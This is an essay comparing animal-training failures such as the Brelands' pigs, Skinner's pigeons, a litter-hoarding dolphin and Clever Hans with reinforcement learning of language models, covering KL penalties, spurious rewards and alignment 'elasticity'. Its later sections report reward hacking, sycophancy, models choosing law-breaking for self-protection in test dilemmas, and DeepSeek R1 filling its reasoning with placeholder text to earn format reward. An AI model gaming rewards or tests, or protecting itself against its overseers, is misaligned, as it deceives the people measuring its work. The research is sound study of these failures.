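Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that pigeons make short and long pecks. Rewarding the two kinds differently changed how often the birds made long pecks but had no effect on the short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal way of feeding. A bird's first pecks at a key were short, regardless of how it had come to make them. So an experimenter who only counts pecks may be adding together two kinds of behaviour, only one of which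 is controlled by reward.

In a later study by Sanabria and colleagues, pigeons pecked much less under a similar rule, as Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) note in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*. The procedures differed, since a peck turned the light off at once only in the earlier work. Lesaint and colleagues think the birds may have differed as well. In experiments with rats, some animals go to the signal while others go to the place where the food will arrive. An animal of the second kind would lose little food under the cancelling rule.

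### A coin as a signal for food

The pigs' coins, much like the lit key, came to signal food, because every meal came shortly after a pig handled a coin. The pigs then began to treat the coins like food. Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and dunk it, and chickens pound it on the ground.

Experiments with pigeons and rats support the idea that animals treat a signal like the reward that follows it. When experimenters showed hungry and thirsty pigeons one light before food and another before water, most birds made movements like eating at the first light and like drinking at the second. Lewon and Domjan describe a similar result in rats. A lit lever slid into the cage for 15 seconds, and then food arrived. The rats licked and gnawed the lever, although they didn't need to touch it to get the food. Other rats, whose reward was pleasant brain stimulation, mostly sniffed and pawed at the lever.

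The baseball hens fit this explanation particularly well. The cage had kept them from touching the ball, so reward could not have strengthened chasing it, just as it could not have strengthened a pigeon's first peck. But the hens had watched the ball roll many times just before they ate, so they could have learned that a rolling ball came before food.

The capsules fit this explanation less well. Food also followed capsules that the trainer had set down by hand, yet the chickens rarely grabbed a capsule until it was rolling. Perhaps a small moving object resembles an insect and sets off a response that a still one doesn't. If so, the signal was only part of the cause, and it would help to know how an untrained chicken reacts to a rolling capsule.

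If the coin attracts rooting because it signals food, then instinctive drift depends partly on learning, whereas the Brelands described it as learned behaviour giving way to instinct. The pig roots rather than pecks because of its nature, but it has to learn that the coin signals food before it will root the coin. Staddon and Simmelhag explained their pigeons' wall-pecking in a similar way and thought their theory covered instinctive drift too.

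### A calculation of the conflict

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, turned this explanation into a reinforcement learning model. They simulated a pigeon under the cancelling rule. Each time the key lights up, the pigeon gets food, worth 1, if it holds back and nothing if it pecks.

The simulated bird learns three numbers from experience. Two are the average rewards for holding back and for pecking, Q(hold) and Q(peck). The third, v, is the average reward that follows the light, whatever the bird does. An ordinary learning program would choose by comparing the first two. Dayan and colleagues added an innate pull towards pecking that is proportional to v, so that the better the light predicts food, the more the bird wants to peck it. The bird holds back with probability p:

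p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ = μ × [(1 − ω) × (Q(hold) − Q(peck)) − ω × v]

The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the innate pull counts relative to what the bird has learned about its actions. The number μ (mu) sets how consistently the bird picks the option with the stronger total pull.

After enough trials Q(hold) is 1 and Q(peck) is 0, so the bird has learned perfectly well which action pays. Since it eats only when it holds back, v settles at the same value as p. With μ at 5, solving the formula gives these results:

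| Weight of the innate pull (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

In simulations by Dayan and colleagues, the bird's success settled near 100 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and near 40 per cent with a weight of 0.8. At the higher weight, it does worse than if it chose between the two actions at random, even though its estimates of them are correct. At a weight of 1, it ignores those estimates but still eats on about a quarter of trials, because a bird that pecks often is rarely fed after the light, which weakens the pull towards pecking.

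The formula can also produce the Brelands' odd result with hunger. Suppose that hunger doubles the value of food. All three learned values then double, and so do both sides of the conflict. At a weight of 0.5, the bird improves from 69 to 76 per cent. At 0.8, it gets worse, from 38 to 34 per cent. The change of direction comes at two-thirds, so hunger helps an animal whose learning has the upper hand and harms one whose instinct does. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate hunger or the Brelands' animals, and a fall of four points is small beside what happened to the pigs. But the calculation shows that a hungrier animal doing worse is compatible with a theory in which reward still matters. (A developer who doubles a language model's reward isn't making the model hungrier, so the result doesn't simply carry over.)

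A second simulation put food behind a fence in a maze and a light associated with food somewhere else. With a low weight, the simulated animal went round the fence to the food. With a high weight, it went to the light first from almost any starting point. With an intermediate weight, its choice depended on where it started.

Real animals make similar mistakes. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food on the far side of a bent fence and released dogs at different distances from the fence. From far enough away they ran round it and ate, but when he released them close to it, they ran straight at the food and never reached it. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks had to run away from their food to get to it, and they could not learn to do so.

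The model does less to explain why the pigs took weeks or months to start misbehaving. Slow learning about the coin is an unlikely reason, since most of Brown and Jenkins's pigeons were pecking the key within 40 trials. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal first works out what its actions will lead to, and so can see that giving in to the pull would lose it food. With practice the task becomes a habit, which the animal performs without considering the outcome, and the pull can then compete with the habit on equal terms. This is only a conjecture, which they propose testing by damaging the parts of a rat's brain known to control planned or habitual action and looking for a change in misbehaviour.

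Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many of the model's details with little data to guide them. The weight matters most, because if every animal can have its own, the model can match almost any amount of misbehaviour after the event. Lesaint and colleagues did something like this with a later model. They set a high weight for the stubborn pigeons and a low one for the others, then adjusted the numbers by hand until the simulated birds behaved like the real ones. Their model does also reproduce the finding that birds unable to stop pecking will move their pecks to a second lit key where pecking does no harm. To predict misbehaviour, though, researchers would have to measure an animal's weight in one task and use it to forecast its behaviour in another.

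### How Skinner and his followers reacted

In a 2001 interview quoted by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey called the reaction to the paper "dramatic". Biologists and anthropologists who had found modern psychology too mechanical welcomed it. Many behaviour analysts thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. Skinner "took it that way himself at first", she said, "but we made up with him." He later cited the paper in an article that several scholars debated in print, including Salthe (1984) in *Skinner's practical metaphysic may be impractical*.

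Bailey thought the critics had misread the paper. She said that she and her husband, Keller Breland, had only wanted psychologists to look at other animals again, because psychologists had forgotten how. She acknowledged that he was very outspoken and had probably said things that people took the wrong way.

The paper supports her reading in part. The Brelands wrote that they did not mean to disparage the use of conditioning techniques, and they kept running a business that depended on them. But behaviour analysts in 1961 had reason to feel attacked, because the Brelands also called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory" and claimed that recent work on instinct had done more for their practical control of animals than the learning laboratories had.

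That verdict now looks too broad, because the most promising explanation of the failures comes from Pavlovian conditioning, which is itself part of conditioning theory. Skinner had thought that Pavlovian conditioning was separate from learning by reward and mainly affected glands and internal organs. Lewon and Domjan argue that the two can't be separated in practice. The training that taught the Brelands' pigs to carry coins would also have taught them that coins meant food.

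## Pretrained behaviour that persists under reward

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining. It has no instincts, but these habits are the natural counterpart to the rooting and pecking that animals bring to their training. Such habits could persist under reward in at least three ways, only one of which matches what the Brelands saw.

The mildest possibility is selection, in which reward makes some of the model's existing behaviours more common and others rarer, but seldom creates new ones. Another is reversion, in which a pretrained behaviour returns because later training or an unfamiliar input has weakened the effect of reward. Instinctive drift is a stricter category, because the pretrained behaviour would have to grow while the rewarded training continued and reduce the model's reward, as rooting left the pigs with less food.

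### How a prior and a reward combine

Developers often want a model to keep some of its pretrained habits, such as writing grammatical sentences. One way to do this is a KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy's probabilities away from those of an earlier version of the model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) Training then looks for the policy π that maximises:

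average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the earlier policy and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where r(y) is the reward for answer y, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives:

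π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the prior with each answer's probability scaled up according to its reward.

Suppose the earlier model does what the developer wants 1 per cent of the time, and that doing so earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0.

| β | Factor applied to the rewarded behaviour | Its probability under the best policy |
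|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With β at 1, the model would keep failing about 97 per cent of the time however long it trained. Always doing what earns the reward would raise the average reward by 0.99, but the penalty would be log 100, or about 4.6.

The KL penalty can keep a pretrained habit common, which might remind somebody who saw only the task reward of the pigs. But it doesn't make the habit grow, because the formula never takes the rewarded behaviour below the 1 per cent where it started. A bigger reward also always helps, because doubling it has the same effect as halving β, whereas the pigs did worse when they were hungrier. In the simulated pigeon of Dayan and colleagues, the innate pull grew with the value of the food, but the pull of a KL penalty does not depend on the reward.

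Many researchers leave the penalty out, but the prior still matters because training starts from it and stops after a limited number of steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single update in nearly the same form as the formula above, with each word's new probability proportional to its old one times exp(η × advantage), where η (eta) is the step size. If every update used the exact average reward of each answer, n updates would multiply the prior by exp(nηr), so stopping after n updates would be like training with a penalty of β = 1/(nη). Real training does worse than this for rare behaviours because a model learns only from the answers it happens to produce.

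### Random rewards that raised test scores

If reward mostly selects, the result of training should depend heavily on what the model already does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for 300 steps each, using a different reward for each copy, and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent.

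| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss carried no information about which answers were right, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did.

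Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65.0 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. (The paper's table gives 35.0 per cent for answers without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) When the model was trained with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6 per cent. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3 per cent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

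Shao and colleagues then tested whether the code habit was responsible. They made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose to 64.4 per cent. With the same opening, the score of one of Meta's Llama models fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it no longer improved the Qwen model. Under the same restriction, the reward for wrong answers still improved the model's MATH-500 score, so the model must have had other useful habits too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Llama model gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of task while almost never writing code.

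The untrained model's score may also make the gains look larger than they are. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the Qwen model's performance by 19.4 per cent without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the team's. If such text can raise performance nearly as much as random rewards, some of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had.

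Most models outside the Qwen family did not benefit from random rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed about the same or got worse. OLMo2 did improve when it was rewarded for correct answers.

### Why a coin toss might help

A random reward should weaken each habit as often as it strengthens it, as in the earlier example of two actions that earn the same reward. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, a precaution in the training program, keeps these effects from cancelling out.

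The program generates a batch of answers and then makes several updates from it. To keep the model from changing too much, it compares each word's new probability with its old one and stops pushing a rewarded word up once the ratio passes a cap, commonly 1.2. A word that starts at 1 per cent reaches the cap at 1.2 per cent, while a word at 50 per cent can climb to 60. A word at 90 per cent can never reach its cap, which would be 108 per cent. This limit, called clipping, therefore cuts short more of the chance increases for rare words than for common ones, and over many updates the model's most common habits could become more common still.

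When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards brought no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance. Their 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but they state the clipping explanation more firmly in the abstract of their 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of words. They also calculated that the ordinary push from an answer's reward is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model cannot be learning from clipping. They think clipping mainly makes the model's answers more predictable, which may help a model that is usually right and harm one that is usually wrong.

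The calculation does not settle the question, because a bias 17 times smaller than the ordinary pushes from random rewards could still have the larger effect over thousands of answers. Those pushes go in both directions and tend to cancel, while a consistent bias adds up. The runs without clipping are better evidence, but the two teams got conflicting results from them.

Another explanation is that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving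 stored answers.

Shao and colleagues' results partly support the memorisation explanation. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than any of the models' training data, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But the Qwen model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which memorised answers would not explain.

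Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model already is, because a model that usually answers correctly has fewer wrong answers to be rewarded by chance. They found that a strengthened Llama model gained from random rewards, while a smaller Qwen mathematics model did not gain as much. This result doesn't rule out leaked test problems as an explanation, because they report signs of a leak in the strengthened Llama's parent models as well.

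The mathematics of Chen and colleagues also doesn't explain the gain from random rewards. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, each correct answer gets 1 and the average is 0.75, so the 12 correct answers receive a total advantage of 3. By their formula, random rewards reduce this total by 3 on average, to zero. The same is true for any number of correct answers. Their argument may explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why the average run improves.

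### A model that changes partway through pretraining

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked answers by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining. Early copies hardly improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later copies learned from correct rewards but little from random ones. Some runs with random rewards made large gains when they started from copies saved after mid-training began, a final stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused text.

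The most informative experiment used two copies of the model, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early in mid-training. Each copy wrote a set of answers, then both copies trained on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times.

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Ordinary pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
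| Ordinary pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Ordinary pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The copy from mid-training gained more from the same answers and rewards. Its advantage must therefore come partly from something in the model itself, whereas Chen and colleagues' account would suggest that it comes only from having written better answers.

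Mao and colleagues also replaced the question in each training prompt with random symbols. A copy of the model saved later in mid-training started at 20.5 per cent on real problems. Its best run reached 68.5 per cent when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23 per cent when the instruction was removed too. The instruction alone was apparently enough to trigger the model's mathematical habits, and some of the random updates strengthened them.

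The best runs should be treated with some caution. The random rewards in the run that reached 80 per cent contained no correct answers, but picking the best of 16 runs requires them. The average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. The experiment shows that small, undirected changes to the weights can be enough to bring out useful habits, but not that random rewards reliably have this effect.

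### The comparison with pigeons

Rewarding a model by coin toss is close to Skinner's feeding pigeons by the clock, because in both cases the reward doesn't depend on what the learner does. The behaviour that increased was also one the learner already had. The pigeons that Timberlake and Lucas watched all stepped and bobbed along the feeder wall, and random rewards made the Qwen model write more of the Python it already wrote. If coincidence were the whole explanation, each run should have strengthened a different habit, as Skinner expected of each bird. Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping look closer to that pattern, since they did well or badly by chance.

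The causes probably differ, however. The pigeons' movements seem to come from expecting food, whereas the Qwen model never encounters its reward, which the training program uses only to change the weights. Skinner's pigeons also got food every time, but a model that always earned the same reward would learn nothing. Shao and colleagues confirmed this for a reward that was always 0.

### Whether reward adds anything new

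Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested selection with correct rewards. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, they were overtaken by the base models, which had the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

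A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would have only about a 23 per cent chance of solving B.

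Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if training had selected them from what the base model already wrote.

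Making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's did not fully restore its range. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Under the formula above, a β this small should barely constrain the model, so the formula does not explain why the range shrank.

These results support selection, but whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Repeated selection can also produce new behaviour, as it did when Pryor's chicken learned to dance. A model trained only on a fixed set of problems has less opportunity to develop new behaviour this way.

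*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, by contrast, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually do so. They found that learning from a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of problems a model could solve, so the limit comes from this kind of training, not the model's size. Shao and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to the amount of computing used in open research projects, which is much smaller than what the leading companies use.

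### When later training undoes earlier training

Older behaviour can return only after something weakens the training, so reversion needs a different kind of evidence. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. They call the tendency to revert "elasticity" and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original probabilities. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have changed a model, the faster it reverts when further training pushes it the other way.

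Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts the next word well can also store text in less space. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between the pretraining text and the much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. They prove that when a little new data disturbs this division, the fit to each set worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the set's size. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the examples of good behaviour should worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one.

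In the experiments, the models' trained performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models were near their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

The proof leaves out an important feature of real training, the order of the data. It assumes that the model fits all the data together, whereas developers train on the pretraining text first and the examples of good behaviour later. The proof also concerns learning from examples rather than from reward.

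The direction of the later training matters too. If researchers train a model towards its old behaviour and it returns to that behaviour, the training alone may explain the result. A fairer test would train the model towards a third behaviour, equally far from the other two, and check whether it drifts back to the pretrained one. Ji and colleagues cite work in which harmless further training weakened models' safety, which is closer to this test.

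Unfamiliar input could have a similar effect without any change to the weights. In Shao and colleagues' work, a sentence about Python in the prompt changed one model's score by almost 29 points. If safety training mainly taught a model to begin its answer with a refusal, a user who got it to begin differently might see the older behaviour. The Brelands' baseball hens, which played well until somebody took the cage away, are a loose parallel.

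On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss the broader question of whether a well-behaved model will drift into bad behaviour after enough modifications, even if developers keep testing it and correcting what they find. One argument is that there may be many more ways for a model to be secretly badly behaved than to be well behaved, so random changes are more likely to make it secretly badly behaved.

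A commenter objected that broken fine-tuning should by default send a model back towards the base model. The commenter expected this to cause some incoherent bad behaviour, but not harmful goals. If a model behaves badly because developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, the commenter would call that ordinary reinforcement learning, not drift.

Researchers can distinguish reversion from random drift by checking whether the damaged model is getting closer to the base model. Clymer and colleagues ran only a small test, with invented dilemmas in which a model could break the law to protect itself. A Llama model with 70 billion weights changed little with further training. In GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, bad choices became more common and then less common again. Clymer and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect that the hypothesis is either wrong or not a serious problem.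 They add that most bad behaviour seen so far resembles that of characters in the pretraining text or something that reward encouraged.

The Brelands kept rewarding their pigs for banking coins, but the pigs rooted more and more anyway. Even clear evidence that a model reverts once a trained habit is no longer rewarded would be closer to extinction than to what happened with the pigs.

### Looking for instinctive drift in a model

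Shao, Yue, Ji and their colleagues explained their results without drawing on the Brelands' work, so the comparison with instinctive drift was made in hindsight. None of their experiments is a clear case of such drift.

The simple policy gradient formula gives a reason to expect drift to be rare. Suppose a model chooses between a habit and an alternative, with probability p of following the habit. The expected change in the habit's logit is:

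α × p × (1 − p) × (reward for the habit − reward for the alternative)

If the habit earns less reward than the alternative, training always lowers its probability, p, on average, whereas the pigs' behaviour moved in the wrong direction for weeks. The decline may be very slow when p is near 1, because the model seldom tries the alternative.

Two of the models that Shao and colleagues trained had a harmful pretrained habit of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, used code in 92.2 per cent of its answers, but was right 39.9 per cent of the time with code and 61.5 per cent without it. A version of OLMo2 trained on sample conversations used code in 98.0 per cent of its answers, and was right 21.0 per cent of the time with code and 40.0 per cent without it. When training rewarded correct answers, both models used less code. In the Qwen model, switching from code to plain language accounted for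 93.9 per cent of the average gain. The habit shrank because it reduced reward, which is the opposite of instinctive drift.

The same OLMo2 model got worse at mathematics when it was rewarded for format or for wrong answers. When only answers without Python could earn these rewards, the losses became gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points. The pretrained habit of writing Python therefore reduced accuracy under the original rewards. Those rewards did not measure accuracy, so an answer full of bad code could still earn the full reward for format.

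The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found also falls short of instinctive drift, because their models' average reward rose while they lost the ability to solve some rare problems. A Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained without clipping improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then got much worse at around step 150. This decline looks more like the pigs', but the model's rewards were random, so it lost no reward by getting worse. It got worse because the updates had become enormous.

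The formula still allows some drift. It describes an average over many updates, and chance can make a habit more common for a while. A habit that is rewarded on one task may also spread to another, as the goblins did, and reduce reward there. In that case the model's total reward could still be rising, whereas the pig was getting steadily worse at its only job.

A convincing case of instinctive drift in a model would need a single task with a fixed reward rule, on which the model first did well. The habit would have to be present in a copy saved before reinforcement learning, and it would have to become more common over several separate runs as the model earned less reward. Researchers would also need to check that the model was returning to earlier behaviour, because unstable training can ruin a model without reviving anything it did before.

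## Reward hacking, and whether animal trainers foresaw it

The Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting their coins. Trainers and AI developers also face the opposite problem, in which the learner earns high measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Reward hacking increases the reward, whereas superstitious behaviour makes no difference to it and instinctive drift reduces it. The circling bicycle was a reward hack, and the goblins in OpenAI's models were probably a mild one. Both follow from the law of effect, so one might expect animal trainers to have foreseen such cases.

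### A definition with two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They distinguish the proxy, which is the reward that training uses, from the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Each policy π earns an average total of J(π) under each of them. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

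J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, a change from π to π′ would raise the measured reward and make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms. The designer values each room in points but may reward the robot differently.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
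| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen, which is worth more |

The table covers only robots that always clean the same rooms. If a robot can also act at random, even the first row becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 a day and does work worth 0.5. The proxy ranks it above a robot that cleans only the kitchen every day, which earns nothing but does work worth 1.

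Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any pair of rewards, some change in policy raises one while lowering the other. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same total. The proof shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues also mention experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards for nine tasks and saw reward hacking in five.

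*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy, as when higher average speeds usually mean shorter commutes. The proxy is hackable if the policy that earns the most proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A learner that falls short of the ideal but still improves on the reference policy has therefore not hacked the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

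### The trainers' argument

The case for the trainers' foresight is that animals do more of whatever brings them food. This is never exactly what the trainer wants, so animals will find and exploit the difference.

The Brelands' pigs are an exception to the claim that animals do more of whatever brings them food. The equivalent claim about reward holds better for AI models trained by policy gradients, at least on average.

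The mismatch between the reward and what the trainer wants has the strongest support. The proof by Skalse and colleagues shows how little mismatch it takes to make reward hacking possible, and trainers have a practical reason to accept some. They need a brief event to reward, but the result they want, such as a clean pool, may take all day.

The learner is much less certain to find the difference between the proxy and the true reward. Skinner's dog had too little time to find the loophole in its lesson, but a program trained on a fixed reward has plenty. Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

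Economists noticed the problem too. Their version is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about measures that stop working once people aim at them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective.

### A dolphin paid by the piece

The best-known animal case is a dolphin called Kelly, who lived at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi. The trainers there gave dolphins fish for bringing them litter that visitors had dropped in the pool. Tim Hoffland, the former director of training, told Eveleth the story for *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*. Kelly got the same amount of fish for a small piece as for a large one. When no trainer was nearby, she hid her finds under a rock, and later she brought the trainers small pieces. The staff noticed that she often went straight to the bottom of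 the pool, but they found the pile only when they drained the pool to replace some glass.

According to a 2003 Guardian article quoted in *Thanks for the fish!* (2018), Kelly tore a piece off the hidden paper each time a trainer passed. Hoffland mentions small pieces but not tearing. In *Minding the Planet*, Liebert reposts another part of the story, in which Kelly caught a gull that flew into the pool and gave it to the trainers, who gave her lots of fish. She then saved a fish from her meal and used it as bait for more gulls.

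These are anecdotes. Hoffland worked with Kelly for years, and her pile of rubbish supports his account of the hoarding, but nobody seems to have recorded how many pieces she handed over or how many fish she earned. Eveleth suggests that Kelly planned ahead and knew to hide her strategy from the trainers. The litter story doesn't require either, because the law of effect is enough to explain why a dolphin would go back for another scrap if the first one earned a fish and the rest of the paper was still there. Ted Turner, who manages the dolphins at Kelly's later home in the Bahamas, attributes all her behaviour to what people have reinforced.

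If the story is true, it fits Skalse's definition well. Suppose a whole sheet of paper earns one fish, and so does each scrap of a torn sheet. A dolphin that hands over three scraps and leaves the rest under a rock earns more fish than one that hands over the whole sheet, but the pool is dirtier. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, whether this is reward hacking depends on the reference policy. Kelly still did better than an untrained dolphin, which would leave all the litter in the pool. The gull-baiting is a clearer failure, because it brought in gulls that would otherwise have stayed away.

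A trainer who noticed the hoarding could base the reward on the size of each piece instead. But even in this case, Kelly was the only dolphin in the pool to work out the trick.

### Dolphins rewarded for something new

A learner that tries more things should find more faults in its reward. In 1969 Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly reported on innovative behaviour in dolphins, in a paper known as "The Creative Porpoise". According to Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, one dolphin began to produce new behaviour spontaneously, and the trainers then got the same result by training a second.

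Behaviour analysts have often cited the report as a demonstration that a trainer can reward novelty itself. Holth (2012) re-examined the original in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and found this conclusion questionable. One difficulty with any such experiment is that a trainer who rewards only new acts also stops rewarding old ones, and animals often vary their behaviour when an expected reward does not come.

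The dolphins in this report did not hack their reward, since the trainers wanted new behaviour and got it. But whichever explanation is right, the report suggests that the way a trainer gives food can affect how many different behaviours an animal tries. A trainer who wanted to avoid loopholes would have some reason to reward variety sparingly.

### The horse that watched the questioner

Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner. People changed their posture slightly as Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping. Hans's owner didn't know he was giving these cues himself. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

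Hans had learned an unintended way to earn his reward, but his case does not quite meet Skalse's formal definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy reward to be higher for the behaviour the designer likes less. As long as the questioner knows the answer, a horse that watches people may earn the same reward as one that can do arithmetic, even though the designer prefers the arithmetic.

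AI researchers often call this kind of error goal misgeneralisation. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a game-playing agent that always found a coin on the right of the screen. It learned to move right, and missed the coin when the researchers put it on the left. The remedy in both cases is to vary the conditions, as Pfungst did in his tests of Hans and as researchers could do by training the agent with coins on both sides.

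Hans also shows that an animal can learn to take cues from the person who judges its answers. He only had to learn that people's movement came before the reward, not why they moved. The counterpart in language models is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A model could likewise learn this from human ratings without reasoning about the raters.

### Models that change the test

Like Kelly's scraps of paper, some reward hacks by language models satisfy the rule with very little work. According to ICLR Blogposts, DeepSeek's R1, early in its training, earned reward for the required format by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here" where its reasoning should have gone.

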